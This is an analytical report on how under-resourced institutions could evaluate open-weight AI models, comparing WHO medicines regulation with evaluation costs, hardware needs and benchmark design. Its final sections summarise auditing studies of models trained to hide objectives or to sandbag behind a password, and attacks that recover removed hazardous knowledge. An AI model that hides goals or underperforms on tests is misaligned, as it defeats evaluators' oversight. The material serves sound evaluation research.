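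AI systems can now search open-source software for flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched widely used open-source programs without human help. They found most of the flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 others. The same month, Google announced that its own AI agent had found 20 flaws, mostly in open-source software. Searching no longer requires an experienced programmer with time to spare, but somebody still has to check the results. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws wore out his team. An institution without a security specialist can now get a long list of suspected flaws quite cheaply but may be unable to tell which are real.

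### Reading code and testing weights

Software is much easier to inspect than an AI model because programmers write code for other programmers to read. Anyone who doubted Heartbleed could look at the faulty lines, and any competent reviewer could confirm the repair, which was a check on the message's length. An evaluator who finds that a language model gives dangerous advice can't point to the one weight among trillions that causes it, or confirm a repair by reading the weights. If only two people studied a critical change in readable code, there is little reason to expect many volunteers to study the inside of a model.

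Most model evaluation is therefore more like what Freund did than like code review, because the evaluator watches behaviour and looks for something odd. Freund knew what was normal, since the same login should take about the same amount of computation every time. But a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and if it behaves harmfully only after a rare phrase, the rest of its behaviour will look fine.

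However, far more people talk to a popular model than ever opened OpenSSL's source files, and many faults take no technical skill to recognise. A Senegalese shop steward can see that a chatbot has the notice period wrong. The many-eyes claim is probably more accurate for faults that ordinary users encounter and understand than it was for code. It is weaker for dangerous abilities and hidden behaviour, which users rarely come across by accident.

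### What regulators can do at each maturity level

Medicines regulation, by contrast, assumes that somebody with authority has to check a product before the public gets it. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades national regulators from 1 to 4, using a questionnaire and assessment method called the Global Benchmarking Tool. The tool covers functions such as authorising products for sale, licensing companies, inspecting factories, testing samples, monitoring side effects and overseeing clinical trials.

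*Africa's Regulatory Transformation*, a summary by the consultancy Sathguru, describes level 1 as having only some elements of a regulatory system and level 2 as a system that partially performs its essential functions. *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*, a WHO press release published on WebWire in August 2026, describes level 3 as a stable, well-functioning and integrated system and level 4 as an advanced one that keeps improving.

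In December 2025, 19 countries were at level 3 or 4, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), the department's annual report. The total was 62 including countries on WHO's separate list of high-performing authorities or the transitional version of that list. WHO added Kazakhstan in April 2026 and Mozambique, the tenth African country at level 3, in August (WHO, 2026). If nothing else has changed, the totals are now 21 and 64, so about two thirds of WHO's 194 members have either scored lower or not had a full assessment. WHO's *Health products regulation and prequalification* lists a shortage of skilled staff as one of the main problems in poorer countries.

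East Africa has both kinds of regulator. *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)* (Mashingia, Aineplan and colleagues, 2025) lists 92 factory inspectors at Tanzania's regulator, which is at level 3, and two at Burundi's, which is not. Burundi's whole agency has 33 employees for 13 million people.

Suppose a pharmacy in Burundi sells a malaria tablet made in India. The regulator can buy a packet like anyone else, and a laboratory can measure whether the tablets contain the right amount of the right drug. This result is weak evidence about the next batch, because its quality depends on how the factory is run, which somebody has to inspect. Testing the packet also can't show whether the drug cures malaria, which requires trial data and people able to judge them, or whether it harms one patient in ten thousand, which requires a system for collecting reports from clinics.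 Regulators at levels 1 and 2 perform these functions only partly or not at all.

The first kind of check is common. The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) reported that 46 of its member countries, or 98%, could carry out quality assessment of medical products, while only seven had regulators at level 3 (up from two in 2018). But testing has not kept bad products off the market. WHO's annual report estimates that one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries may be substandard or falsified. All of these medicines could physically be tested, but many were sold through informal sellers and online markets that a weak regulator does not reach.

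### A test that everyone accepts

A laboratory testing the malaria tablet can follow a monograph instead of inventing its own method. A monograph is a published standard for one medicine that sets out how to identify the substance, how much of it there should be and how much impurity is acceptable. WHO publishes monographs in *The International Pharmacopoeia*, and an expert committee oversees their upkeep (WHO, 2026). WHO explained in its *Mifepristone monographs information webinar* (2026) that its new monographs for the drug mifepristone let manufacturers, regulators, laboratories and purchasing agencies assess quality consistently. A small laboratory with working instruments and a trained chemist should get the same result as a large one.

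Model evaluation mostly has no equivalent. Researchers share many sets of test questions, but there is no general agreement on which ones a model has to pass, what score it needs, or how hard testers should try to draw out its abilities. Two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous without either breaking a rule. A small institution then has to defend its choice of method as well as its result, and the developer will usually know more about methods.

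Another difference is that published test questions can contaminate a model's training data, whereas publishing a medicine's standard does not change the tablets being tested. An AI equivalent of a pharmacopoeia would therefore need a supply of new or secret tests, and someone trusted to keep them.

### How reliance works

Regulators that can't assess a product fully can turn to reliance. WHO runs a service called prequalification, in which its own specialists evaluate medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests for countries that lack strong regulators. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* and *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* describe the usual route for a product bought by aid agencies:

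1. A regulator approves the product. Vaccines need this before they can go to WHO, but medicines can skip it.
2. The manufacturer applies to WHO, whose team evaluates the dossier (the file of evidence on quality, safety and effect) and inspects production.
3. If the product meets international standards, WHO prequalifies it.
4. The manufacturer submits the same dossier to the regulator of a country that takes part in the reliance scheme.
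5. The regulator receives WHO's assessment reports and inspection findings, and commits itself to a decision within 90 days.
6. It tells WHO and the manufacturer what it has decided within another 30 days.

The national regulator still makes its own decision, but it does not have to repeat the evaluation or visit the factory. By the end of 2025, 69 national authorities were taking part in the scheme for medicines and vaccines. WHO counts 198 new registrations in 2025 and 1,712 in total across this scheme and related ones for medicines approved by strong national regulators, diagnostics and mosquito-control products.

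Regulators can approve medicines quickly when they rely on another authority's assessment. Zambia approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, in 12 working days in November 2025, and Zimbabwe took 18. Both used assessments by authorities on WHO's high-performers list. For changes to products already on sale, such as a new production site, WHO reports that most approvals under reliance arrived within six months, compared with several years by the ordinary route. These are WHO's figures for its own programme, and lenacapavir was a prominent drug with wide support for quick approval. The figures also measure only speed, which a regulator could achieve by approving applications without reading them, so the case for reliance rests on the quality of the original assessment.

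Countries that rely on WHO are also exposed to problems at WHO. After cuts in foreign aid, its regulation department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025, which its director called a considerable loss of knowledge. A country with no assessors of its own would struggle to notice if the reports became less thorough.

### Pooling a region's experts

Neighbouring countries can also share the work. Seven regulators in the East African Community, a regional bloc, have assessed medicines jointly since 2015. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community* describes the procedure. A company applies to Tanzania's regulator, which checks that the file is complete, and Uganda's regulator leads the factory inspection. Two national regulators write a first review by day 65, and all seven discuss it by day 90. The company may then face up to three rounds of questions, each expected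 to last about 180 days. After a positive recommendation, the company applies to each country separately.

The scheme became faster with practice. The median joint assessment took 553 days in 2015 and 259 in 2023, according to a review cited in allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026). Mashingia reports in *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* that national assessments had fallen from about 24 months to between 8 and 14 months for products that went through the joint process.

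National authorisation is now often the slowest step after a shared scientific review. *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities* reports that about 202 products were reviewed in roughly ten years and 107 were recommended. National regulators were supposed to authorise a recommended product within 116 days, but they took far longer. Shared expertise shortens the scientific work, but it doesn't give a ministry more administrative staff or a reason to prioritise another body's recommendation.

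Joint factory inspections also serve as training, because two inspectors from experienced regulators work alongside one from a regulator with fewer resources. Mashingia and colleagues say this builds skill and confidence, much as absorptive capacity theory would predict. Several of them work for the bodies involved, so they are well placed to know, but their data measure how long each step took rather than what inspectors learned. Whether an inspector from Burundi could lead an inspection afterwards remains untested.

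The African Union is now extending this to the whole continent. In October 2026 its African Medicines Agency, based in Kigali, opened a hub for training regulators and seven expert committees, covering subjects from vaccine evaluation to laboratory testing. Countries still make their own decisions. By then, 34 of the Union's 55 members had ratified the agency's treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026). The African Union founded the agency in 2019, so pooling on this scale has been slow to set up even with staff and a treaty.

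### The power to withhold approval

A company needs a medicines regulator's permission to sell a drug legally, and even a weak regulator can refuse. Training can't give a model evaluator this power. It also helps regulators get much of what an evaluation requires, because the company has to hand over its dossier, open its factory and pay for the inspection. Uganda's regulator charges $8,000 for inspecting a plant outside Africa, and Burundi's charges at least $6,000. If inspectors find faults, the company has to submit a plan for correcting them before it gets a certificate. Of the 37 factories in the East African records, 24 received a certificate and three failed. Another five didn't receive one because they never sent in their corrections.

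Developers of open-weight models do not apply for approval in most countries where people will use their models. Authorities there therefore receive no dossier with the weights and no fee to pay for tests, and nobody can recall the copies if a model does badly in testing. Medicines regulators can order a recall and cut off the legal supply, although the trade in falsified drugs shows that their control is imperfect.

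A regulator with the right legal powers could still forbid banks or hospitals from using a particular model. It would need evidence to justify the order, and with no applicant to supply it, the regulator would have to produce that evidence at its own expense.

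## What it costs to run an evaluation of an open-weight model

The cost to a regulator of producing its own evidence depends on the kind of test. A set of written questions can cost less than $50, while running its own copy of the largest model for two weeks can cost more than $20,000. Much of the difference comes from hardware, above all memory.

### How much memory a model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculation. The space they take up is the number of weights times the number of bits that store each one, divided by eight to give bytes. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and its documentation page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists a 4-bit format:

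2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB)

The actual files are somewhat larger because the 4-bit format adds a shared scaling number for every 32 weights and Moonshot kept some parts of the model at higher precision. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, downloaded the files and measured 1,561 gigabytes (GB), or 1.56 TB.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token. Most of the model consists of 896 blocks called experts, and each token passes through 16 of them. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may use different experts.

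| Chips | Memory per chip | Total memory | Room for 1,561 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | No |
| 8 Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 1,536 GB | No, 25 GB short |
| 16 Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 2,256 GB | Yes, on two linked machines |
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | Yes |
| 32 Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 2,560 GB | Yes, on four linked machines |

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so a machine with exactly 1,561 GB would not be enough. vLLM is a free program for running models. Its developers' *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. It describes the model as "barely" fitting on one B300 machine and puts the minimum for B200s at 16 chips. The vLLM setup guide, *Kimi-K3* (2026), gave a minimum of 1,680 GB, which was estimated before the release.

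K3.1 Pro has since overtaken K3, but it needs the same hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with further training. The models just behind it are much smaller. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gives K3.1 Pro 341 points, Tencent's Hy4 327 and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 324. Hy4 has 774 billion weights and the DeepSeek model 552 billion, which at 4 bits per weight would take up about 387 GB and 276 GB. Either would fit on eight H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. A university with an older server could therefore run a model close to the best open-weight one, but not K3.1 Pro itself.

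Some capable models are small enough to run on one chip. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, and Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B* advises users to allow 17 to 19 GB of memory for a 4-bit copy, which a good gaming computer has. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, noted in August that it scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's general index, one point behind two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. A small research group can study such a model thoroughly on its own computer, but it can't assume that a larger model from another company has the same faults.

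### What compression does to a safety test

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which is compressed by rounding the weights so that each takes fewer bits. *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ Int4*, one volunteer's quantized version of the Qwen model, has 19.54 GB of weights, down from 55.56 GB. Rounding changes nearly every weight a little, so the quantized model's safety behaviour may differ from the original's.

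Kimi K3 is an exception at 4 bits. Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights from the stage at which a model learns to follow instructions, so the 4-bit version is the original and testing it needs no correction. Developers of other models often train at 16 bits and leave others to round the weights.

Studies have found that the effects of quantization vary by model and are hard to predict. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often five models refused harmful medical requests at three levels of precision. Two became clearly less safe at 4 bits. One of them, Meditron-7B, refused only 10.2% of the requests at 16 bits and 7.3% at 4 bits. The differences between models were much larger than the effect of quantization, with refusal rates at 16 bits ranging from 10.2% to 74.9%. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that compression can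 also make a model refuse more often, so an evaluator can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

Stronger compression seems riskier. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models with questions that invite a stereotyped answer when the correct answer is "unknown". Compressed to 3 bits, the models showed some bias on between 6% and 21% of the questions that had produced none at full precision, and they chose "unknown" 17.4% less often.

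An evaluator could measure the effect of compression by running both the original and the compressed copy and comparing them, but people usually compress a model because the original doesn't fit. The volunteer who compressed Qwen had a chip with 32 GB of memory and could not run the 55.56 GB original on it. A university that used *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a copy of K3 that stores most weights in about 2.5 bits each, would face the same problem. The copy should take up roughly 875 GB, which fits on eight H200s. If it refused a dangerous request, the university would not know whether the original refuses it too.

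Testing a compressed copy still makes sense if people use that copy. A health ministry whose clinics run a 4-bit model on laptops should test the 4-bit model, since it would learn less from the developer's results for the 16-bit version.

### Two thousand prompts through hosted access

Hosted access avoids the memory problem because somebody else owns the chips. Suppose a regulator has 2,000 prompts of about 1,000 tokens each, and the model answers each with about 2,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Kimi K3's price at launch as $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. One run then costs:

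2 million × $3 per million + 4 million × $15 per million = $6 + $60 = $66

K3.1 Pro is cheaper, at $2 and $10 according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), so the same run costs $44. Batch processing costs 60% of the standard price according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*, so the regulator would pay about $26 if it can wait for the answers.

Answer length is the least certain of these figures. K3 always reasons before it answers, at the highest effort by default, and the customer pays for the reasoning as output. If the average output were 10,000 tokens, a run on K3.1 Pro would cost $204. Artificial Analysis needed 132 million output tokens to run K3 on the nine evaluations in its general index. At the launch price, those tokens would cost $1,980, excluding input.

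The answers also need scoring. A simple program can score multiple-choice questions, but free text needs a person or a second model, known as a judge. Using a judge adds about $18 at K3.1 Pro's prices if it reads the prompt, the answer and 500 tokens of instructions, then writes a 200-token verdict. The judge can also make mistakes, and it may be no better at Wolof than the model it is scoring, so a person still needs to check a sample.

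Commercial hosts of open-weight models are another source of error. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the official weights of three models on its own machines as a reference and compared the results with those from commercial hosts. On the worst hosts, GLM-5.2 got half its reference score or less on a set of hard science questions because the hosts cut it off before it had finished reasoning. On a test of using software tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on some hosts, compared with 37% on the reference machines. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

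These tests measured ability, but the same faults could distort a safety test. If a host stops a model before it finishes working out how to make a toxin, the evaluator may conclude that the model can't do it. A small institution can guard against such errors fairly cheaply by recording the host, date and settings, and repeating the test with a second host.

This budget covers level 1, rerunning public tests, and level 2, writing new ones for a local language or law. It also covers trying better instructions, the simplest part of level 4. But none of this requires open weights. Willison notes that K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. The same 2,000 prompts would cost about $44 on GPT-6.1 Sol or $88 on Claude Opus 5.5, if the answers were equally long.

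### An agent evaluation

An agent evaluation costs more because the model reprocesses the record of its earlier work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that record, the model processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 tokens over a 50-step task, or 1.275 million in total. At K3's launch price, that would cost $3.83, not counting output. Moonshot charges 90% less for text its computers have recently processed, which would reduce the cost to about 52 cents.

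The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public project that runs agents on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and records what each agent costs to run. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), HAL spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 task attempts in total. That averages $1.84 per attempt and about $4,400 per model.

Costs vary widely around these averages. One pass through all the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and other tools, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. Costs on software benchmarks are similar. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model, and that a version that includes images costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive model.

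Kimi K3 seems cheaper than these extremes. Artificial Analysis puts its cost at $0.94 per task on the July version of the general index, which includes long agent tasks as well as ordinary questions. At that rate, running a 300-task benchmark once would cost $282.

A more expensive agent evaluation is not necessarily a better test of the model, because much depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. On a benchmark of 300 web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold completed 40% for $1,577, while another completed 42% for $171. On GAIA, an agent that cost $2,828 got 28.5% right, and one that cost $1,686 got 57.6%. An evaluator without the skill to choose a good scaffold can therefore spend more on computing and still underrate the model.

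Evaluators also need skill after the run, because a team that looks only at the final score would miss problems with the test itself. When HAL's researchers went through their records, they found that faults in the test environment had affected about 40% of the attempts on two benchmarks. On another benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline customer-service tasks as originally written.

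Grading an agent's work can also cost more than running the agent. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, which bears on whether AI systems could speed up their own development. An agent based on OpenAI's o1 used about $400 of hosted access per paper. Grading its work cost $66 per paper with a small judge model, but would have cost about $830 with o1.

### Paying for repeats

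An agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a single attempt is weak evidence of its reliability. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, performance can drop from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Agents evidently complete some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally, since a 60% chance of success on every task would put the second figure at only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%.

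Running each task several times multiplies the cost. With eight attempts per task, HAL's cost would rise from $40,000 to about $320,000, or roughly $35,600 per model, and the 300-task test of Kimi K3 would rise from $282 to $2,256.

For dangerous abilities, what usually matters is whether the model ever succeeds, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model completes a dangerous task in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success in k attempts is:

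1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, eight attempts have a 34% chance of revealing the ability, and the evaluator needs 59 attempts to reach 95%. At HAL's average of $1.84 per attempt, 59 attempts cost about $109 for one task and $10,900 for a hundred. A small institution that can afford only one attempt per task will probably miss such an ability and may report that the model is safe.

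Hosted agent evaluations mostly belong to levels 1 and 2, but they use agent tasks instead of simple questions. For a few thousand dollars more, an evaluator can do the part of level 4 that uses better scaffolds and repeated attempts.

### Why question sets shrink more than agent tests

Much smaller tests can give nearly the same result. In 2022, Stanford researchers ran 30 language models through a large set of tests called HELM, and the open models took about 19,500 chip-hours in total. A later analysis found that HELM could have ranked the models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. tinyBenchmarks cut a 14,000-question knowledge test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%.

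This works because most questions add little information. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for examinations, describes the chance of a correct answer with an equation such as:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A question that all models get right, or all get wrong, can't help rank them. A question is most informative when a model has about an even chance of answering it correctly. Many of these questions measure the same thing, so a well-chosen hundred can replace thousands.

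*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) applied the same idea to agents by keeping only tasks with a success rate of 30% to 70% in earlier attempts. Across eight benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. It reduces the work by a factor of about 2 to 3.5, far less than for question sets.

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks that can be cut, partly because they are small to begin with. One that HAL uses has 50 programming problems, and another has 45 papers to reproduce. Chance also affects scores more when there are fewer tasks. If a model passes half of 50 tasks, the standard error of its score is about 7 percentage points, and with only 15 tasks it rises to about 13. A task that separates models well under one scaffold may not do so under another. Cutting tasks also doesn't make the remaining ones shorter or cheaper to run.

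EarlyEval reduces the cost of an evaluation by predicting from the first part of an attempt whether the agent will succeed, then stopping the attempt early. This had little effect on overall scores in three benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that adding tasks brings diminishing returns for rankings, and that some benchmarks separate models much better than others. An institution with little money may therefore do better running one well-chosen benchmark than parts of several.

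Most of these methods aim to preserve rankings, but a regulator usually needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous, however it ranks. Ndzomga found that when the scaffold changed, predictions of the actual score became less accurate, while the rankings stayed stable. His filter also removes the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability would probably first appear. Shrinking a question set also makes rare harmful answers easier to miss. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 500, a random sample of 100 prompts has only an 18% chance of including such a prompt, compared with 98% for the full 2,000.

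### Two weeks on rented chips

An institution that wants its own fixed copy of a model can rent chips to run it. Renting eight chips for two weeks comes to 8 × 24 × 14 = 2,688 chip-hours, so each dollar in the hourly price per chip adds $2,688 to the bill.

In July, Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or $2 per chip-hour. The prices in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* are based on $2.50 per chip-hour. Newer chips such as the B300 normally cost more to rent, but K3 needs fewer of them. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens per second per chip at $0.10 per million tokens, or about $2.20 per chip-hour. That figure uses "hyperscaler pricing", the rates of the largest cloud companies, and a small customer should expect to pay considerably more.

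| Model | Chips | Price per hour | Two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that fits in 640 GB, such as a 4-bit Hy4 | 8 H100 | $16 | $5,376 |
| Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro | 8 B300 | $17.60 or more | $5,900 or more |
| Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro | 32 H100 | $64 | $21,504 |

Renting gives evaluators the control over the model that levels 3 to 5 require, but hosted access is cheaper for simple questions. The $21,504 rental cost would pay for nearly 490 hosted runs of the 2,000-prompt test.

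Institutions that rent chips also pay for the time staff spend getting the model to work. Lambda, another company that rents out chips, describes a setup for K3 with two machines, a fast network link between them, about 1.9 TB of shared storage and Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers. Hyperstack's engineers had K3 answering questions 11 minutes after they started the software, but they were experienced. A university group that spends its first three days fixing errors would pay $4,608 for 32 H100s before it could ask the model any questions.

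Buying a machine instead would remove the time pressure, but the institution would then have to download the model to it. Without interruptions, downloading K3 takes about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second and about two weeks at 10 megabits per second.

A rented machine that can run a model gives an institution level 3, a fixed copy on hardware it controls, and enough computing power for at least some of level 5, the study of internals. It may not have enough memory for level 4, fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb for training every weight is 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software also stores how it is changing each one. Qwen3.8-27B would need about 432 GB, which fits on eight H100s. K3 would need about 45 TB, or at least 156 B300s.

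Cheaper methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. They need enough memory to hold the model, plus some working memory. K3 barely fits on one B300 machine, so even these methods would probably require a second. An institution with $6,000 can therefore do serious level 4 work on a small model, but not on the largest one.

### Staff time

The published figures cover hosted access, chips and marking, but not wages. For a small evaluation, wages are probably the largest cost. If a labour lawyer needs ten minutes to write and check each local question, 2,000 questions take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. At $15 an hour, the lawyer's wages come to $5,000, over a hundred times the $44 it costs to run the questions. Reading a tenth of the answers at two minutes each adds nearly seven hours.

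An institution that reruns a public test doesn't have to write its own questions. If it wants local questions, an AI model can draft them in minutes, but someone who knows the law still has to check them, because a mistake in the answer key causes correct answers to be marked wrong.

In larger evaluations, compute can cost more than staff time. The chips for K3 cost $64 an hour, more than most engineers, so it makes sense to prepare and rehearse everything on a small model first. Agent evaluations can be expensive in both compute and staff time, since somebody has to read long records of what the agent did and decide whether a failure came from the model or from a broken test.

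Institutions would spend less on evaluations if they shared their full results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that laboratories, universities and auditors often pay separately to run the same benchmark on the same model, then publish only a score. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group, has created a common format, Every Eval Ever, for sharing full results so that others can reuse them. A regulator with no computing budget could then examine a model's individual answers from someone else's test, though it would have to trust the setup of the team that ran it.

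### Falling prices and rising bills

Computing prices are falling quickly, which might seem to solve the problem. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and estimated:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

β₂ measures how the cost of reaching a given score changes over time. On tests of scientific knowledge and mathematics, this cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year among the models that offered the best value. Across all models, it fell about half as fast. The estimates for programming show a similar pattern but are less certain because they are based on 21 prices.

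Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The newest models were larger and used more tokens to reason, which outweighed the lower price per unit of computing. The cost of running a whole benchmark therefore stayed flat or rose.

Moonshot's models show both effects. K3's predecessor, K2.6, cost $4 per million output tokens and used 166 million of them on Artificial Analysis's nine evaluations, for a total of $664. K3 used fewer tokens, but at $15 per million they cost $1,980, about three times as much. K3.1 Pro then cut the token price by a third. Qwen3.8-27B scored within a point of far larger models and can run on a laptop. IntuitionLabs reports that Willison got 15 to 30 tokens per second from it on a well-equipped MacBook Pro. At that speed, the 2,000-prompt test would take between a day and a half and three days, with no charge for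 tokens.

Falling prices help people who want a certain level of ability from any model more than they help people who have to check a particular one. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a price drop of about threefold per year to better algorithms and training. Many of those improvements arrive in new models, so they make K3's successors cheaper to run but reduce the cost of running K3 itself much less.

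If costs keep falling by a factor of five to ten each year, an institution with a tenth of the money it needs today could afford to test an equally capable model 12 to 17 months from now. That would be a different model, and people would already have been using today's model for a year or more.

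## Experiments on what weight access and skill each add to an evaluation

An institution that can pay for the chips still needs people who know how to use them. If access and skill multiply each other's effect on scrutiny, weights should help experts a lot and beginners very little. Most experiments have used experts and varied only their access. A few newer ones use AI agents as investigators, so researchers can hold access constant and vary the investigator's skill.

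### Expert teams looking for a planted secret

In an auditing game, researchers train a secret into a model and auditors try to find it. The researchers know the secret, so they can tell which auditors were right, something nobody can do with an ordinary model.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model had a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models like, such as chocolate in recipes, and was then trained to hide them. Four teams investigated it without knowing any of this. The three that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth team failed to find it, as it could only send the model text and read its replies.

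This suggests that deeper access helps, but four teams is a very small sample, and the successful ones also had the training data. Open-weight developers usually withhold training data, so someone who downloads a model has more access than the fourth team had but less than the other three.

*Diff Mining* compares the scores that a modified model and its original give to each possible next token, then lists the tokens on which they differ most. Anyone with both sets of weights can do this without the training data. On a public copy of the Marks model, the list contained traces of at least a third of the 52 beliefs. On Spanish text, colour words came up, which matched a planted belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. The method would suit an evaluator checking a derivative of Qwen, because the original is public, but an evaluator checking Qwen itself may have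 no earlier version to compare it with.

In a harder game, experts failed even though they could see inside the models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied sandbagging, where a model hides an ability by doing badly on a test. They work at Anthropic, the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Two sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the ability remained. The other three were harmless, but the team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

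Three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but they could not train the models. They judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they judged two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

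Permission to train did give the auditors one very useful technique, which was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test. This restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters less to a regulator that only wants to know what a model can do, because the score after training measures that either way.

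The study had only one team of auditors, and the opposing team designed the models to defeat it. In a practice game with simpler models, methods that used only inputs and outputs mostly worked within 40 person-hours, although the auditors missed one sandbagger. Jordan Taylor, the study's first author, has since written that, in his personal view, people can usually find a planted hidden goal if the model is aware of it, though he expects this to get harder.

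The main game took 240 person-hours, or six working weeks for one person, and the auditors had developed most of their methods beforehand. Outsiders who test closed models before release often have much less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Open weights remove that deadline. But the paper's highest level of access combines full access to the model with comprehensive information about how the developer trained, protected and tested it, while a download provides only the model.

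### Estimating the worst case with and without weights

Expert evaluators get a clearer benefit from weights when they want to know how badly a model could behave. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight published methods to make Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, forget hazardous biology. They then tried to bring the knowledge back, using five attacks that changed only the model's input and six that changed its weights or internal activity. The table shows how the original model and three of the treated versions scored on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would get 25%.

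| Treatment | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best attack on weights or internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best input attack raised the second model's score by just two points, so an evaluator who could only send prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. With access to the weights, the evaluator would have found nearly all of it. The last treatment held up better, but it damaged the model so much that its writing was often not fluent. Fine-tuning undid the leading methods within 16 training steps.

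Che and colleagues also found that the attacks on weights used less computation than the best input attacks. Models that were vulnerable to fine-tuning also tended to be vulnerable to input attacks, and fine-tuning usually recovered more. An evaluator can therefore use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what a new, cleverer prompt might achieve. Since the model has only eight billion weights, a university group with one good GPU could repeat much of this work. But the experiment doesn't show how well a group without machine-learning experience would do it.

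### What a test of the released version misses

Most small institutions will test a model as the developer released it. To find out how much this misses, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared released models with copies whose safeguards they had removed. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, and estimated how dangerous each was with a simple product:

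effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge × share of dangerous requests the model answers

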